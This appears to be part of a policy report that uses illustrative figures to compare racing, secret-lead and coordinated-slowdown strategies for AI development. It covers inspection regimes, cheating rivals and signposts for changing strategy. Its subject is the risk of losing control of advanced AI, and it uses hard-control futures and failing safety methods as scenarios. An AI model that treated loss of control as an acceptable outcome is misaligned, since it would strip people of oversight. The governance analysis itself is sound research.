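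*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 role-playing games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Players found it hard to cooperate and often deceived each other, even after agreeing to slow down. These findings rest on the organisers' recollections of invented crises, so they are better for suggesting futures to test than for estimating how likely each one is.

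Gan simulates policies on speed and diffusion but mostly varies one assumption at a time around a single scenario, whereas robust decision making varies them together. In climate research, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) goes further by comparing policies across different structures for climate-economy models, without giving each structure a probability. AI researchers would find that harder to do because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, AI forecasting has few independent models, and a single team or person usually builds each influential one.

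### Three strategies in eight futures

The following test is an illustration of the method. Its percentages are not forecasts. Takeoff is either slow or fast, diffusion is slow or fast, and control is tractable or hard, which makes eight futures. The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H × 2^(−d/h)),

where H is the cumulative hazard without any delay, d is the number of months of delay spent on safety work, and h is the number of months of such work that halves the hazard.

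If control is tractable, racing carries a 25 percent risk (H = 0.29) and six months of safety work halves the hazard (h = 6). If control is hard, racing carries a 75 percent risk (H = 1.39) and halving the hazard takes 24 months (h = 24).

Racing gives no delay. A secret lead gives 12 months of delay when diffusion is slow and 3 when it is fast, if the leader spends the whole lead on safety. A common slowdown gives 12 months when takeoff is slow but only 3 when it is fast, because governments and companies are still negotiating when the dangerous period begins.

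In a future with slow takeoff and hard control, a common slowdown of twelve months is half of h. The hazard therefore falls from 1.39 to 0.98 (1.39 × 2^(−0.5)), and the risk is 63 percent.

| Takeoff | Diffusion | Control | Racing | Secret lead | Common slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Tractable | 25% | 7% | 7% |
| Slow | Fast | Tractable | 25% | 19% | 7% |
| Fast | Slow | Tractable | 25% | 7% | 19% |
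| Fast | Fast | Tractable | 25% | 19% | 19% |
| Slow | Slow | Hard | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| Slow | Fast | Hard | 75% | 72% | 63% |
| Fast | Slow | Hard | 75% | 63% | 72% |
| Fast | Fast | Hard | 75% | 72% | 72% |

If all eight futures are equally likely, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Racing | Secret lead | Common slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Worst case | 75% | 72% | 72% |
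| Largest regret | 18 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| Futures with a risk below 10 percent | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Racing is certain to lose on every line because the formula assumes that delay can only reduce the hazard and that falling behind does a country no harm.

The secret lead and the slowdown get the same score on all four criteria but fail in different futures. The secret lead does worse when takeoff is slow and diffusion is fast, and the slowdown does worse when takeoff is fast and diffusion is slow. The choice between them therefore depends on whether fast diffusion is more likely than fast takeoff. If fast diffusion has a 70 percent chance and fast takeoff a 40 percent chance, and neither depends on how hard control is, the slowdown's average risk is about 3 points lower than the secret lead's. Rivals' released models were only months behind in 2026, which favours the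 slowdown, although a lead in unreleased research could be longer.

Gan's more detailed model also gives similar risks for joint and solo pauses. The global risk is 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months and 29 percent if only the leader does. But only a joint pause can last longer without letting the rival overtake. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent if the danger ends when one country finishes, but the risk is still 79 percent if the danger lasts until both finish.

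The difficulty of control matters much more than the choice of strategy. The secret lead and the slowdown both average 13 percent when control is tractable and 67 percent when it is hard. Getting below 10 percent takes about 9 months of safety work in the tractable futures and about 89 months in the hard ones, which is far more time than any of these strategies provides.

### Hiding methods while admitting inspectors

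The leader can also combine the two strategies by guarding its methods but letting inspectors check its pace. If this works, the leader gets the longer of the two delays, which is 3 months if takeoff and diffusion are both fast and 12 months otherwise. The average risk falls from 40 to 37 percent, and the risk is below 10 percent in three futures rather than two.

All of this gain comes from the two futures with fast takeoff and slow diffusion, where the secret lead provides time that the late slowdown does not. If inspectors leak the developer's methods, diffusion becomes fast in those futures too. The lead shrinks to 3 months, and the average risk returns to 40 percent, the same as with a slowdown alone.

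Inspectors should therefore see as little of the research as they can while still doing their job. Counting chips and checking how large computing clusters are used reveal less than reading experimental results. But inspectors who never see the research may miss an advance that needs little computing power.

### Building inspection capacity first

The slowdown's weakness in this test is its late start. Governments could train inspectors, pass the necessary laws and agree on procedures before takeoff. If the slowdown then started on time, it would give 12 months in all eight futures.

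| Criterion | Combination, no leaks | Combination, inspectors leak | Slowdown prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 37% | 40% | 35% |
| Worst case | 72% | 72% | 63% |
| Largest regret, with every strategy available | 12 points | 12 points | 0 points |
| Futures with a risk below 10 percent | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Preparation is the only change that improves the worst case, because no other change helps when takeoff and diffusion are both fast. Even with preparation, the risk is still 63 percent in every hard future.

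The preparedness pilot gives some support for starting early. Mengesha and colleagues judged that in most cases a government could not use the ability it needed in time unless it had prepared beforehand. The shortage was worst for loss of control and concentration of power. However, a government could have trained inspectors and everything else ready and still find that its rival refuses to sign an agreement. It would then be back to choosing between racing and using up whatever lead it had.

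### A rival that breaks the agreement

A rival might also sign and then cheat. Suppose there is a probability b that it secretly breaks the slowdown and reaches superintelligence first, and that the leading country considers this as bad as a catastrophe. Suppose also that the leading country would certainly win if it raced. In a future with slow takeoff and hard control, the slowdown's chance of a bad outcome is

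b + (1 − b) × 0.626.

Racing has a 75.1 percent chance of a bad outcome. The two strategies are equally likely to end badly when the chance of a successful breach, b, is 0.334, and racing does better when b is higher.

The same calculation for the other futures gives lower limits:

| Future | Risk if both countries keep the slowdown | Chance of a breach above which racing does better |
|---|---|---|
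| Slow takeoff, hard control | 63% | 33% |
| Slow takeoff, tractable control | 7% | 20% |
| Fast takeoff, hard control | 72% | 11% |
| Fast takeoff, tractable control | 19% | 8% |

The limit on the chance of cheating equals 1 − exp(−R), where R is the hazard that the delay removes. This limit is higher when control is hard because there is more hazard to remove, even though safety work removes it more slowly. A late slowdown removes so little hazard that even a small chance of cheating makes racing look better. Preparing in advance would raise the last two limits to 33 and 20 percent.

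These limits rest on assumptions that favor racing. A country that races may still lose, and if the chance of that is 20 percent, the limit in the slow, hard future rises from 33 to 47 percent. The rival's victory may also be less bad than a catastrophe. A rival that wins by racing would itself run the 75 percent risk, so the countries disagree only about the remaining 25 percent, in which people survive under the rival's system. If the leading country considers that outcome half as bad as a catastrophe, the limit is 50 percent. If it considers that outcome no worse than its own victory, racing never does better. In Gan's main example, a rival that cheats also still finishes the takeoff second.

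The chance of a successful breach is the chance that the rival tries multiplied by the chance that inspectors miss it. In Gan's example, catching 32 percent of attempts is enough to deter cheating on average. At that detection rate, slowing down is better only if the rival has less than a 49 percent chance of trying, since 0.49 × 0.68 is about one third.

A government that is certain its rival will cheat needs inspectors who catch two thirds of attempts. Gan measures monitoring by m, the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme. The chance that they miss it during a response window of w months is exp(−m × w). With a 12-month window, catching two thirds requires an m of about 0.09 a month. That is nearly three times the 0.032 that deters cheating on average, and more than the 0.056 that either country would pay for in Gan's example. A voluntary agreement would not satisfy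 a government that was sure its rival would cheat, though it might satisfy one that only suspected it.

Deterring a follower takes more monitoring when it is closely matched with the leader. Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader and six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Misuse, power and lost benefits

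The test counts only one kind of harm, a loss of control during takeoff. Adding other harms could change the ranking.

Concentration of power would probably count most against the secret lead, because a few people would control a system that nobody else knew about. If the leader has a 5 percent chance of abusing its power in an equally harmful way whenever it avoids a catastrophe, the secret lead's average risk rises from 40 to 43 percent, which breaks the tie in favour of the slowdown. If the chance of abuse is 17 percent, the secret lead does no better than racing. Racing and slowdowns can concentrate power too. A country that wins a race may dominate the others, and a government could use an agency that can halt any training run against its opponents.

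The effect on misuse is harder to predict, because secrecy keeps a model from defenders as well as criminals. A slowdown gives defenders time, but attackers can still use the models already in circulation. Mengesha and colleagues provisionally found that existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber crisis, but that in some loss-of-control scenarios 12 of the 13 abilities they rated were indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of those 12 were missing. If the finding about biological and cyber crises holds up, hospitals and security teams may be able to reduce misuse without developers changing their pace.

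Delay also postpones medical and economic benefits. In the tractable futures, a 12-month delay lowers the risk by 18 points, or 1.5 points a month. Somebody who would accept 18 points more risk to have the benefits a year sooner should prefer racing. That preference would be extreme if the catastrophe meant human extinction, but more reasonable if people could recover from it. Sarma and colleagues warn that the harms of excessive caution are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

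The formula also ignores the risk of running existing models during a delay and gives fast and slow takeoffs the same hazard. In Gan's model, a slower takeoff is riskier. If it lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the global risk rises from 80 to 87 percent with racing and from 7 to 26 percent with a 24-month mutual pause. The test may therefore be too optimistic about slow takeoffs.

### Signposts for changing strategy

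A government could wait to see which future it is in before choosing between a secret lead and a slowdown. If it always found out in time and chose correctly, its average risk would be 37 percent, less than 3 points lower than if it chose blindly. Preparing the slowdown in advance lowers the average risk by 5 points. Watching for signposts is still useful, but it should not replace training inspectors.

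| What to watch for | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains in capability take less and less time | Fast takeoff | Begin the slowdown if inspectors are ready; otherwise spend any existing lead on safety |
| Rivals repeat unpublished advances within weeks | Fast diffusion | Stop relying on a secret lead and put more effort into a common slowdown |
| Safety methods stop working on newer models | Hard control | Seek a longer delay and cheaper monitoring to sustain it |
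| Inspectors find undeclared chips or unexplained training runs | A possible breach | Inspect immediately, and prepare to resume development |
| A developer's unpublished methods appear in a rival's work soon after an inspection | Leaks through inspectors | Limit inspectors to checking how developers use computing power |

Researchers disagree about how automatic the responses should be. Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that trigger a fixed response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what it means when a system crosses one.

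Mengesha wants firmer commitments. Companies and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating how they would respond to certain events and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The plans would have to explain the response as well as the trigger. In experiments where players must jointly pay to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses when nobody knows how much is enough, even among players who want to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player doubting that the others will act. Some existing commitments may increase that doubt. Anthropic, for example, has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards.

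The eight-futures test suggests treating the decision to slow down differently from the decision to resume. If a government loses four months of a possible 12-month delay confirming that takeoff has begun, the risk in a tractable future rises from 7 to 11 percent. If it mistakes a legitimate training run for a breach and abandons the slowdown after three months, the risk rises to 19 percent. In a hard future, the same mistake raises the risk from 63 to 72 percent. A false alarm that starts a slowdown delays progress by some months, which companies can partly recover, but one that restarts a race may be impossible to reverse because the rival will respond.

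A warning sign could therefore automatically trigger inspections and a temporary limit on the largest training runs, while resuming the race should require confirmation from more than one source. Both decisions need frequent monitoring. Sarma and colleagues expect annual assessments to be too slow if AI advances quickly, and a nine-month takeoff could begin and end between two annual reviews.
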